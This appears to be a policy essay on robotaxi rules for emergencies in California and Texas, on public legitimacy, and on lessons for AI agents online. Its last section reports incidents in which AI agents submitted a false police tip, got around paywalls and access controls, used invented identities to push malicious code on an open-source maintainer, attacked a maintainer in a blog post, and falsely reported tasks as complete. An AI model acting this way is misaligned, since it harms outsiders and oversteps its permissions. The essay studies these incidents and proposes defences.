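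The DMV's announcement describes a stronger rule than its regulations contain. According to the announcement, any car already inside the area "must exit" and no more may enter, but the regulations only require the company to direct its fleet to do so. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed the definition to match AB 1777 after commenters objected to draft language that went beyond the statute. It can still restrict a company's permit if cars remain in an emergency area. But a fire captain who has read only the announcement may expect a directive to require more of the company than it does.

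### The stranding on July 4

Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Nobody sent a directive that night, according to Live in the Future, so the two-minute rule was not tested. Live in the Future still treats the night as proof that the rule can't work.

The city may not have been able to send one. If San Francisco had given notice on July 1, the first day it could, the companies would have had until about mid-August to provide the necessary information. The statute also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action, and fireworks on July 4 are expected. The traffic jam might have qualified once it threatened to delay an ambulance, but by then the cars could no longer have driven away.

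The 2024 draft had listed an impediment on a road among the reasons for a directive, and that wording would have suited a traffic jam better. For a planned event, a city would do better to tell companies about street closures in advance, as NACTO recommends. CBS News reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie has asked the state for stronger rules for both large public events and major emergencies.

### Fines after 30 minutes

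The fines came from Senate Bill 1246, by State Senator Dave Cortese. Cities supported it because AB 1777 did not require companies to send anyone to a car that was causing an obstruction, as Conklin (2026) explained for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Companies had to answer the phone, but the crew might still have to clear the road.

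*No Driver, No Oversight?* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese) described a version of California's SB 1246 that would guarantee first responders a company contact at the scene within ten minutes. A later State Assembly analysis described limits of five minutes for removing a car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that needed field staff or a tow. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 9, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

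The resulting law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported on October 2. New requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028.

Thirty minutes is a very long time at a fire. Most of the blockages that San Francisco's crews described in 2023 lasted about ten minutes or less, and the Waymo at the Austin shooting was gone within two minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout might have led to a fine, but it was unusually long.

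The threshold also creates an awkward incentive. If a firefighter drives the car away after five minutes, the company avoids the fine without paying for the crew's work. San Francisco's proposed cost recovery fee would address this better if it applied from the first minute. Even so, a company that wants to reach every stuck car within 30 minutes needs staff nearby, and they will often arrive sooner.

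### Texas asks for a plan

Texas has required an authorization and an emergency plan since the end of May 2026, under a law passed in 2025. The plan covers matters like how to reach the company's staff, get a vehicle off the road and recognize that it is driving itself.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), an article for ambulance crews, presents the new rules as following incidents in which robotaxis blocked responders. But legislators passed the law in spring 2025, before the school district began ticketing Waymo and about nine months before the Austin shooting, so neither can have caused it. Austin had been logging problems since 2023, and those earlier complaints may have contributed.

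Texas leaves more to the company than California does. California lets a dispatcher make specific demands of the company and sets deadlines, in seconds or minutes, for meeting them. A Texas plan gives crews instructions, which help only if the company answers and the instructions work. But the authorization requirement matters more than the plan, because Texas previously had no permit it could withhold.

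### Can the companies comply, and do they?

The companies' objection about feasibility is reasonable. They can control the instructions a car receives but not the traffic around it, so a rule that every car must be gone in two minutes would punish them for congestion that others cause. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, made a broader argument against the bill on fines in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). It objected that the bill would add rigid requirements to a reform that AB 1777 had only just begun, and it preferred rules based on performance.

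The point about timing is fair, because SB 1246 became law about three months after the hotline and geofencing duties began, too soon for anyone to know how well they worked. It is less convincing as a reason to reject the bill altogether, since more experience with hotlines would not have brought a tow truck to the scene. A time limit for clearing a blocked street is also a kind of performance rule, because the company can choose how to meet it.

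Companies also shaped the DMV's regulations, and more directly than fire crews did. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* records many changes made in response to comments. Autonomous vehicle companies said the DMV's definitions of remote staff did not fit industry standards, and the department rewrote them. After commenters called it burdensome, the DMV also dropped a requirement that operators of heavy trucks list every local road they would use. Many of these changes were sensible clarifications, and cities could comment too. But commenting on a long draft regulation within a few weeks takes staff and lawyers, so it is easier for a company than for a fire station.

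Companies deserve credit for the improvements they have already made. Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals after the blackout, and Zoox recalled its fleet within a month of the June fire. In 2026, an officer in Austin could clear a street in a way that San Francisco's crews mostly could not in 2023. But the school bus and freeway cases are reasons for caution, because in both the failure recurred after Waymo tried to fix it.

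It is still unclear whether the new duties have made emergency scenes easier to manage. By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published figures on how often companies answered within 30 seconds or how long cars took to leave an area after a directive. Live in the Future wrote in late July that no official had yet sent a directive. The freeway order shows that the DMV is willing to use its new powers, but also that the previous recall had not solved the problem.

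The quarterly reports on stalled vehicles could help, although the DMV's definition of a stall appears to depend on whether a person had to intervene. If so, the reports would leave out most of the stops during the blackout, because those cars drove on by themselves. For commercial fleets, the reports must include the date, time and coordinates of each stall. If the DMV shared them, a fire department could compare them with its dispatch records and see which stalled cars had been on an engine's route.

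## What makes a system legitimate to people who never agreed to it?

A company could comply with all of California's new rules and still face residents who object that nobody asked them before driverless cars appeared on their street. Their objection is about legitimacy, or whether a system or rule is rightful.

Calling a robotaxi service legitimate can mean that people accept it, which a poll can measure. It can also mean that people have good reason to accept it, which someone has to argue for. A service can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Most residents of a city may be content with cars that sometimes hold up ambulances, because few of them have ever waited for an ambulance. A service that treats people well can also become unpopular because of one video.

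### Good results and a fair say

Citizens of the European Union live under many decisions made by bodies they never elected. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes two grounds for accepting such decisions. Input legitimacy comes from trust that the process responds to what the governed want, and output legitimacy from trust that the policies solve their common problems. He argues that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. He also thinks that the more a policy interferes with people's lives, liberty or property, the stronger its justification must be.

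Scharpf's test applies to a state's decision to allow Waymo's cars because that decision is government policy. The cars do well on output when measured by crashes, but the evidence on blocked fire engines is too poor to judge.

Residents of Texas and California had input on robotaxis only through state elections, in which the cars were one small issue among many. In Texas, the elected legislature decided in 2017 to allow robotaxis and keep cities from regulating them. In California, the governor appoints the commissioners who approved paid rides in 2023. Residents have even less say over choices the company makes alone, such as how assertively a car drives past someone at a crosswalk.

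### Fair treatment in the process

People also judge a decision by how the authorities reached it. Tyler tested this on attitudes to the U.S. Congress in *Governing amid Diversity* (1994). In one experiment, interviewers telephoned 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area and described an imaginary congressional committee considering federal aid for hospitals that allow abortions. Some people heard that the committee represented all points of view, and others that most members were on one side. The descriptions also varied in how much the proceedings let people express their views and in what the committee decided.

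In two experiments and a survey, Tyler found that the fairness of the procedure affected how legitimate people considered Congress, apart from whether they agreed with its decisions. However, people may react differently to a real committee, and he notes that another researcher's experiment on the Supreme Court found no such effect.

*What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) drew on interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Their judgments of fairness depended on seven things, including the authorities' honesty, the chance to present their side and the chance to get mistakes corrected.

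California's 2023 approval did poorly by these standards, because firefighters could speak but never had an evidentiary hearing. The state's newer rules are also uneven. A company can request a hearing on a freeway ban, but the road crews its cars endangered have no formal role in the process.

Tyler's findings are about what people accept, so they can't establish what is right. For example, a company could win people over by holding friendly meetings in every neighborhood without changing anything about its cars.

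### A voice for everyone affected

The more demanding all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. According to Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle*, the philosopher Robert Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion, but he worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

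Goodin's version would give a taxi driver in Boston a vote on San Francisco's robotaxis, because Boston might get them next. Fung and Gray also discuss a version that is easier to use, in which people's influence depends on how much a decision affects them. Influence can then take forms other than a vote, such as a right to testify or a requirement that decision makers review the effects on others. A fire crew or a wheelchair user could claim more influence than someone who sees a robotaxi once a month. Passengers already have some influence because they can stop buying rides, but pedestrians aren't customers and don't have that option.

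This version gives up political equality, which *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats as one of the principle's unresolved difficulties. A narrower principle would give a vote only to people subject to a law. San Franciscans would then have a say in state traffic law but not in Waymo's own decisions, since nobody has to obey Waymo. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the narrower principle still needs the wider one to supplement it.

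### Streets as a social experiment

Critics say that a pedestrian in a city with new robotaxis is taking part in an experiment without signing the consent form that a drug trial would require. In *Ethics in Engineering*, Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that introducing a new technology is an experiment if people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. But he rejects individual consent as the test, because it would give each affected person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else.

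He replaces it with 16 conditions that he derives from the ethics of medical research. The table applies six of them to robotaxis in American cities.

| Condition, in brief | Do robotaxis meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone can adapt or stop the experiment | Yes in California, where the DMV suspended Cruise and later barred Waymo from freeways |
| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | Partly, since companies test with human drivers first, but California set no limit on fleet size in 2023 |
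| A democratically legitimate body approves it | Yes at state level, though most cities have no vote |
| The people affected can influence it | Weakly, through complaints and testimony |
| They can withdraw from it | No, unless they can avoid the streets |
| Someone reverses the harm or compensates for it | Partly, since crash victims can sue, but a patient whose ambulance was late may struggle to prove what the delay did |

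Van de Poel points out that a technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Nuclear power has been in use for more than 50 years, but there is little experience of storing its waste for thousands. Similarly, a fleet that has driven more than 270 million miles without drivers is largely no longer an experiment when it comes to ordinary crashes, but it still is in citywide emergencies. San Francisco has had one large blackout and no major earthquake while hundreds of robotaxis were on its streets.

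An experiment should also teach somebody something, and in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe asks who learns. In May 2016 a man died when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot software, hit a truck. The public found out about the crash only in late June, when Tesla published a blog post describing Autopilot as "in a public beta phase". Stilgoe warns of a "privatization of learning", in which companies improve their software while everyone else learns little. Waymo's handling of the blackout fits this description, because the company gave the state details about the stops in confidence and the city couldn't see them.

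The usual reply is that human drivers have always imposed risks on people who never agreed to them. In Senate testimony in 2026, Waymo cited the 40,000 people who die on American roads every year. This reply works well against a demand for individual consent, which would also rule out ordinary cars, but poorly against van de Poel, who doesn't make that demand. Governments also regulated human drivers by making them get licenses, carry insurance and stop for the police.

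### Do fewer injuries suffice?

Many supporters of driverless cars think the crash record is enough to decide whether the cars are legitimate. Borenstein and colleagues quote two ethicists, Sparrow and Howard, who think it would be unethical to sell driverless cars that were less safe than human drivers. But once the cars are safer for third parties, Sparrow and Howard would make it illegal for people to drive, because human drivers would then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

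Axios (2026) reported in July that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, had found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers, as Waymo itself had. Fewer crashes also benefit pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi. A person whom a human driver would hit under a ban on robotaxis has a much stronger complaint against the ban than a motorist stuck behind a stalled Waymo has against the cars.

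But the benefits and burdens still fall partly on different people. The USC Schaeffer Institute's *Rise of the Machines* reports that only 5 percent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had used an autonomous ride service in the past year. Users tended to be younger and better educated. The passenger gets a ride and the company gets a fare, but a blocked street may harm a patient who has never used the service.

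Companies can also leave reasonable complaints unresolved. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away at pick-up and drop-off times, the company refused and no agency overruled it. That left a private company to decide when its cars would share public streets with schoolchildren.

Companies also set terms through design. Borenstein and colleagues quote a Mercedes-Benz manager who said that if a car can save only one person, it should "save the one in the car". They find this troubling because passengers are more likely than pedestrians to be customers, which gives a company a commercial reason to favor passengers.

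Streets may also have to change to suit autonomous vehicles. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, interviewed about 50 developers, researchers and others, some of whom thought the way to make the vehicles work was to simplify their surroundings. The International Transport Forum's *Lost in Transmission* (2024) instead recommends that governments insist on vehicles that suit the streets.

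Fewer injuries probably justify allowing driverless cars, but not every condition under which a company would like to run them. A company could answer the phone, share its data and keep its cars away from schools for an hour or two a day, and still keep nearly all of the safety benefit. Its crash record is a good defense only where the caution that makes its cars block streets also prevents collisions.

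### How residents judge the cars

San Francisco has the best evidence of changing opinion. GrowSF, a local group that favors driverless cars, published polling in *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) that asked voters whether they supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, when the poll sampled 802 voters.

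In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, taken after the blackout, 42 percent considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The favorable share was much lower than in the GrowSF poll, whose question offered no middle answer. Among people who took a side, about 70 percent were favorable in both polls. Those with mixed feelings might divide differently if a pollster pressed them, but the blackout doesn't seem to have turned the city against the cars.

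People who live where robotaxis operate tend to view them more favorably. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reported in January 2026 on a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers. In Waymo's service areas, 52 percent thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere, and about 30 percent of parents would let their children ride in one, compared with 12 percent elsewhere.

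FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in Texas. In Austin, 36 percent of respondents considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas, where Waymo arrived later, and 22 percent in Houston. Austin is also where the school bus violations and the blocked ambulance occurred. In Toronto, where Waymo was still seeking acceptance for tests, residents would allow them only with a human at the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

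Exposure does not always produce confidence. In the Los Angeles survey, only 9 percent rated autonomous vehicles as safe from accidents or injuries, the lowest share for any form of transport, though the gap with Uber and Lyft was too small to be reliable. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 percent of adults nationally would be uncomfortable riding in one. But comfort with riding is a poor guide to legitimacy, because someone may refuse to get into a robotaxi and not mind sharing a street with one.

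Few people answer from experience as passengers, either. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 American adults in early 2026, found that roughly one in 14 had ridden in a self-driving car.

Living among driverless cars seems to affect opinion more than any single incident, at least in San Francisco. The evidence is weak, though, because these surveys did not follow the same people over time. Waymo also chose which cities to enter first, and people there may already have liked new technology.

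Cruise's suspension may also explain part of San Francisco's shift. GrowSF ran its first poll weeks after the fight over the state's approval, while Cruise was still operating, and its second long after regulators had suspended the company. If the suspension did contribute, people warmed to the cars partly because officials had acted on the incidents.

Incidents may damage a company's reputation without reducing demand. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the brand worsened in 2026 even as more people considered using it. People can also accept the cars without accepting the terms on which they run. In the Texas poll, at least 80 percent in each city wanted companies to report every collision to government agencies, and at least 72 percent supported mandatory fines. The poll came from a group called Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States,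 and people agree to strict rules more readily when nobody mentions the cost.

### Are firefighters and city staff rightful governors?

Officials who take control of somebody else's car also need legitimacy. At an emergency scene they have a good claim to it, because firefighters know what a hose or a blocked hydrant means, they have a public duty to act, and no elected politician is there to ask.

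Democracies often give power to people whom nobody elected. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni discuss Scharpf's examples, which include central banks, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Scharpf adds that laws usually set the purposes and means of independent agencies, and that elected majorities can reverse what the agencies do. A fire crew that clears a street comes close to meeting this standard, because its purpose is settled and its chief usually answers to an elected mayor or council.

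Self-interest weakens the claim. A fire department benefits from easier work and from having a company to blame for a slow response. A city that charges a fee for each blocked fire engine has a reason to count more of them. According to Mass Transit, unions representing ride-hail drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter restrictions. Their fear for members' jobs is legitimate but has little to do with ambulances. But the companies have at least as much at stake, so handing them the decision would only replace one interested party with another. The sensible response is to check officials' claims against records.

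The uneven discretion that Lipsky described is harder to fix, because nobody can appeal a crew's decision at three in the morning. The company can complain afterwards, but a resident who waited longer for help while the crew dealt with a robotaxi may never learn the reason for the delay.

Officials' authority should therefore depend on the kind of decision. Crews should be in command at the scene, and they should have to record what they did. But the number of robotaxis a city should have also depends on jobs, buses and street space, which a fire chief knows no better than anyone else. An elected body should decide that number, with the chief as an expert witness. Even a city council is an imperfect choice, because it answers to residents and not to the commuters who also use the city's streets.

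### Hearings, consent, compensation and data

A public hearing is the easiest remedy, and it gives people a voice, which Tyler found they value. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the blackout was also meant to find ways to prevent a repeat. But Waymo left some of the supervisors' questions unanswered, and the supervisors had no permit to withhold. A hearing would achieve more if the body holding it could compel answers or had some power over the company's operations.

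Local consent would provide that power. Britain already requires it for some taxi-like services. But a city with a few angry residents and a well-organized taxi trade might refuse a service that prevents injuries. Van de Poel also worries about the opposite, that a contented majority might approve a technology whose burdens fall on a few people, so he adds protections for vulnerable groups and a fair division of risks and benefits. Consent in stages would reduce both risks. A city could allow a small fleet at first and let it grow as long as response times and blockages stayed within agreed limits, much as San Francisco's airport began with a human specialist at the wheel. In Texas, the legislature would first have to give cities the power to do this.

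Compensation can cover a crew's wages, but a patient in a delayed ambulance would have to prove that the delay made their condition worse. A small charge on every mile would avoid the need for proof. At a hypothetical rate of one cent, the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between March and June 2026 would have raised about $500,000 across all its cities. That could pay for a lot of training, but a single serious injury claim could use it up.

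Published data would make the other remedies work better, because supervisors could ask sharper questions, cities would know what they were agreeing to, and claimants would have evidence. The International Transport Forum recommends sharing data on crashes and near-crashes, as aviation does, while protecting personal and commercially sensitive information. For robotaxis, the data should also cover stops that obstruct others without causing a collision. This remedy should come first because it takes no decision away from anyone. But data alone don't give residents any power. In 2023, the state approved the expansion in San Francisco despite the city's incident log.

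## Which of these lessons carry over to AI agents that act online?

An AI agent can fill in a web form, edit an article or propose a change to a program, and someone who never chose to deal with it may have to sort out the result. That person might own a website, edit Wikipedia or work in a public office that receives forms and tips. Others maintain open-source software, many of them as volunteers, and decide which changes from strangers go into code that anyone can use.

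Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish these people from whoever gives the agent its task. They define an agent system as a model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts, and a person or institution that delegates authority to it. The people it affects may not have delegated any authority, so Zhu and Cai argue that those people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. For robotaxis, a hotline for fire crews partly meets this need, since the passenger app doesn't help a crew.

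### A police tip, a code change and a blog post

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

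Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip and nine days after the company found it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

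The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It left out the organizations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These precautions are sensible, but they also prevent outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgment. In Philadelphia, the impact was small largely because a spam filter caught the tip. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness.

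Ten days after the false tip, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more serious case in its own research. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise across seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

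In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Because the code could not enter the project without approval, the maintainer could stop it by refusing and, unlike the firefighter on Hayes Street, did not have to break anything.

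In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, rejected a change that an AI agent had proposed. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. His authority over what went into matplotlib gave him no control over what the agent published elsewhere.

### How common is this?

These cases are alarming, but they can't show how often agents cause trouble for outsiders. AISI's conditions were unlike those in which the public uses the models, and it warned against generalizing from a small number of events.

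In quieter settings, agents can have the opposite problem and do too little. For *Read and Ignore* (2026), Kozachek and Srivastava built four simulated public-service workplaces, including a city office dividing up a budget and a hospital planning its ward staffing. They placed ten models in them, mostly with prompts as open as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97 percent of these open-ended runs, but wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 19 percent. They tried to probe the limits of the environment in 0.7 percent of all turns. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that the more immediate risk in public services is that agents will leave work undone and write documents that contradict the records.

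Their result is only partly reassuring. Several of the models were small, all were well behind those of late 2026, and the simulated offices had no outside websites or strangers that the agents could disturb. In a follow-up, the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a real problem in 87 percent of these runs, more often than any other model, but in 35 percent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. A resident is also outside the loop if an agent miscounts their budget proposal, and they may never find out why it failed.

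### What the affected person can do

A person blocked by a robotaxi can at least see the problem. The table compares that person's position with that of someone dealing with an unwanted online agent.

| Task | With a robotaxi | With an AI agent online |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize it | The driver's seat is empty | A tip or code change can look like a person's work |
| Find the operator | The plate and permit lead to a company | An account name may lead to nobody |
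| Stop it | A responder can phone the company or, with some cars, drive it away | A site can block an account, but the agent may open another |
| Record the event | Witnesses can film it, though the company has the fuller log | The site has what it received, and the operator has the rest |
| Get a remedy | Crash victims can sue, but the cost of a delay is hard to prove | A site can delete a false entry, but lost time usually stays lost |

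The most basic difference is that the victim of an online agent may not know there is anything to report, whereas people who see a robotaxi incident know about it, even if many don't report it. A fire crew knows when a car is blocking its engine, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing about it. In other tests between April and July 2026, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations, and two of the organizations did not notice, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

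In all the test incidents above, the affected people learned the truth because the organization running the agent disclosed it. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Someone running an agent at home may never look at its logs, and has less reason to report what it did.

Stopping an agent raises the question of who may give it orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In the study, an agent's "owner" is the person who sets it up and controls its permissions, and anyone else who deals with it is a "non-owner". Some agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information or fell for someone impersonating the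 owner. One disabled its own email client to protect a secret but didn't properly check that the secret was gone. Agents also refused some improper requests, such as one to help fake an email's sender. A study like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

If an agent obeys strangers, a bystander can easily stop it, but a thief can take it over just as easily. The same problem came up with a delivery robot that might take advice from anyone near a crime scene. A website owner only needs the power to make an agent leave, not to give it new tasks. The owner would still have to check that the agent had left, because agents in the study sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not.

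### Logs without a complaints desk

The affected person's chances of a remedy depend on what the operator has prepared, and the public documents on agents contain little about this. For *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for signs of controls for tracing an agent's action from the original permission to a possible correction.

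Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly showed a way to contest an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent. The documents covered the agents' own activity much better, with 40 clearly describing the tools and 37 clearly describing monitoring or activity records. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action.

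The audit covers only public documents. A company may have a complaints procedure it has not described, and a research paper about how well an agent writes code has little reason to describe one. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail instead of taking a random sample, and only one person classified them. Another reader might have classified some of the 28 documents with a partial route for complaints differently. The gap between 30 and one is too large for such disagreements to explain, but a gap in what the documents describe can't establish how many agents lack such a route.

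An affected person needs fairly little from an operator. Shi and DiFranzo list the action that involved the person, the authority claimed for it, the organization responsible and a way to get it corrected. This doesn't require a complete log, which might expose other people's data. They also cite Riedl and Desai (2025), who argue that computer science has neglected loyalty to the person represented and relations with third parties, two matters that arise whenever one party acts for another. An agent can serve its user loyally and still treat an outsider badly, as when a browser agent tries every possible way around a paywall.

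### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A robotaxi is in one place at a time, and anyone can stop it with a traffic cone, but a website owner may need to hire someone to keep AI agents out.

A robotaxi company in California or Texas needs a permit that a regulator can withdraw, but someone who sends an agent to fill in web forms does not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers agents as AI systems but does not define "agent". The EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The Act does include transparency duties, such as telling people that they are interacting with an AI. It is less clear how that duty applies to a form that someone may read a week later or not at all.

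AI agents also have far more operators than the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned about remote assistance. Shapira and colleagues built their agents with OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install. They report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents within weeks. Some of those accounts were probably idle or duplicates, but even a small fraction would outnumber Waymo's cars.

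AI agents can add to the burden on bystanders faster than robotaxis can, because agents work quickly and are easy to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a volunteer maintainer has five hours a week to review proposed changes and each review takes 15 minutes, which allows for 20 reviews. An agent that produces a plausible change every three minutes would fill the maintainer's week in one hour, and ten copies would fill it in six minutes. Recruiting a second volunteer might take months, while the agent's owner can start another copy at once. A robotaxi company has to buy more cars to double its fleet.

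Like Lipsky's frontline workers, overloaded maintainers will probably take shortcuts. The quickest is to reject anything that looks machine-made, which can also shut out newcomers who write stiff English.

In other ways, outsiders have a stronger position online than on the street. A website owner can usually refuse any visitor without asking a legislature, whereas a Texas city can't keep robotaxis off its roads. Many online actions also need approval before they take effect, as the code in AISI's test did, and others can be undone by restoring a saved copy. Stopping is also a safer default for an agent than for a car. A stopped car may block an ambulance, but a stopped agent usually leaves only an unfinished task, unless it was halfway through a payment or a deletion.

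### How people already keep agents out

Website owners have long used a robots.txt file to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. Obeying it is voluntary. Owners can add barriers, such as logins, fees and tests meant to tell people from machines. In Anthropic's report, Claude worked around restrictions, which suggests that weak barriers won't stop a capable agent. Anthropic describes most of this behavior as "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete its task, it works around a restriction when it should have stopped.

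Communities that depend on volunteers have written rules for AI-assisted work. Some open-source projects require a person to understand and answer for every change that AI helped to write. Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows obvious signs that an AI wrote it and no person checked it. Such rules save reviewers from arguing over each case. They don't help reviewers identify a well-disguised agent, and the matplotlib case suggests that people who enforce them can suffer personally for it.

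Others have restricted submissions or stopped accepting them. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced an end to their cash rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless AI-written ones. People probably sent most of those reports themselves, with AI's help, but reviewing them takes as long as reviewing reports sent by an agent. Honest researchers lost the reward too. Public offices are more exposed to this problem than most website owners because they have less freedom to turn submissions away. A police department can't close a murder tip line without losing real witnesses, and an immigration office has to accept applications.

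Lawsuits are an option for those who know whom to sue and can afford it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent could shop on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon could identify the company responsible, but the maintainer of a small project dealing with an account under an invented name would first have to find out who was behind it, and then prove a loss that might be only a few wasted evenings.

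### A number plate for agents

An agent identifier would serve the same purpose as a number plate. In one possible design, an operator registers with a trusted body and receives a secret digital key. The operator's agent signs every request with the key, and a website checks the signature against a public list. The site can then admit the agent, refuse it or record its identifier in case someone later complains. Shapira and colleagues report that in February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority of a new initiative on agent standards.

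With such a scheme, the Philadelphia police could have rejected the tip on July 18 or traced it to Anthropic the next day, if their form had checked for signatures. A signature would show who was responsible, but not whether the agent had permission to do what it did. Zhu and Cai make the same point about existing protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another.

Evasion is a bigger problem for AI agents than for cars. A police officer can spot a car without a plate, but a website can't spot an agent by its missing identifier, because people's own browsers don't send one either. An agent that poses as a person, like the one in AISI's test, would leave the identifier off. A website could make a missing identifier meaningful only by asking every visitor without one to prove that they are human, which would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

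One objection to identifiers is that naming an agent's user would expose someone who used it to look up a disease or help write an anonymous tip about an employer. The identifier could name the operator instead, and a registry could hold the user's identity and release it only after a serious complaint. Number plates work in roughly this way, since a passer-by can read the plate but can't look up the owner's address. The registry would still be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

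Identifiers are probably most useful for honest operators. A large company that signs its agents' requests would have a reason to keep them well behaved, because websites could block all of them at once. Signing requests would not stop malicious agents, but it would leave website owners with fewer unknown visitors to worry about.

### No-go rules for websites

The online equivalent of a geofencing directive would be a machine-readable rule with more detail than robots.txt usually contains. A police department might allow agents to read its pages but not to submit tips. A shop might let agents fill a basket but require a person to confirm the purchase.

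Anthropic's instructions to the model that wrote the false tip did not rule out submitting forms. A rule on the police website could have closed this gap, because the department knows better than a distant engineer which of its forms matter. The software that carries out the agent's actions would have to enforce the rule, since a model that works around restrictions may also work around a written request. Nannini and colleagues similarly treat limiting an agent's privileges outside the model as a central compliance problem.

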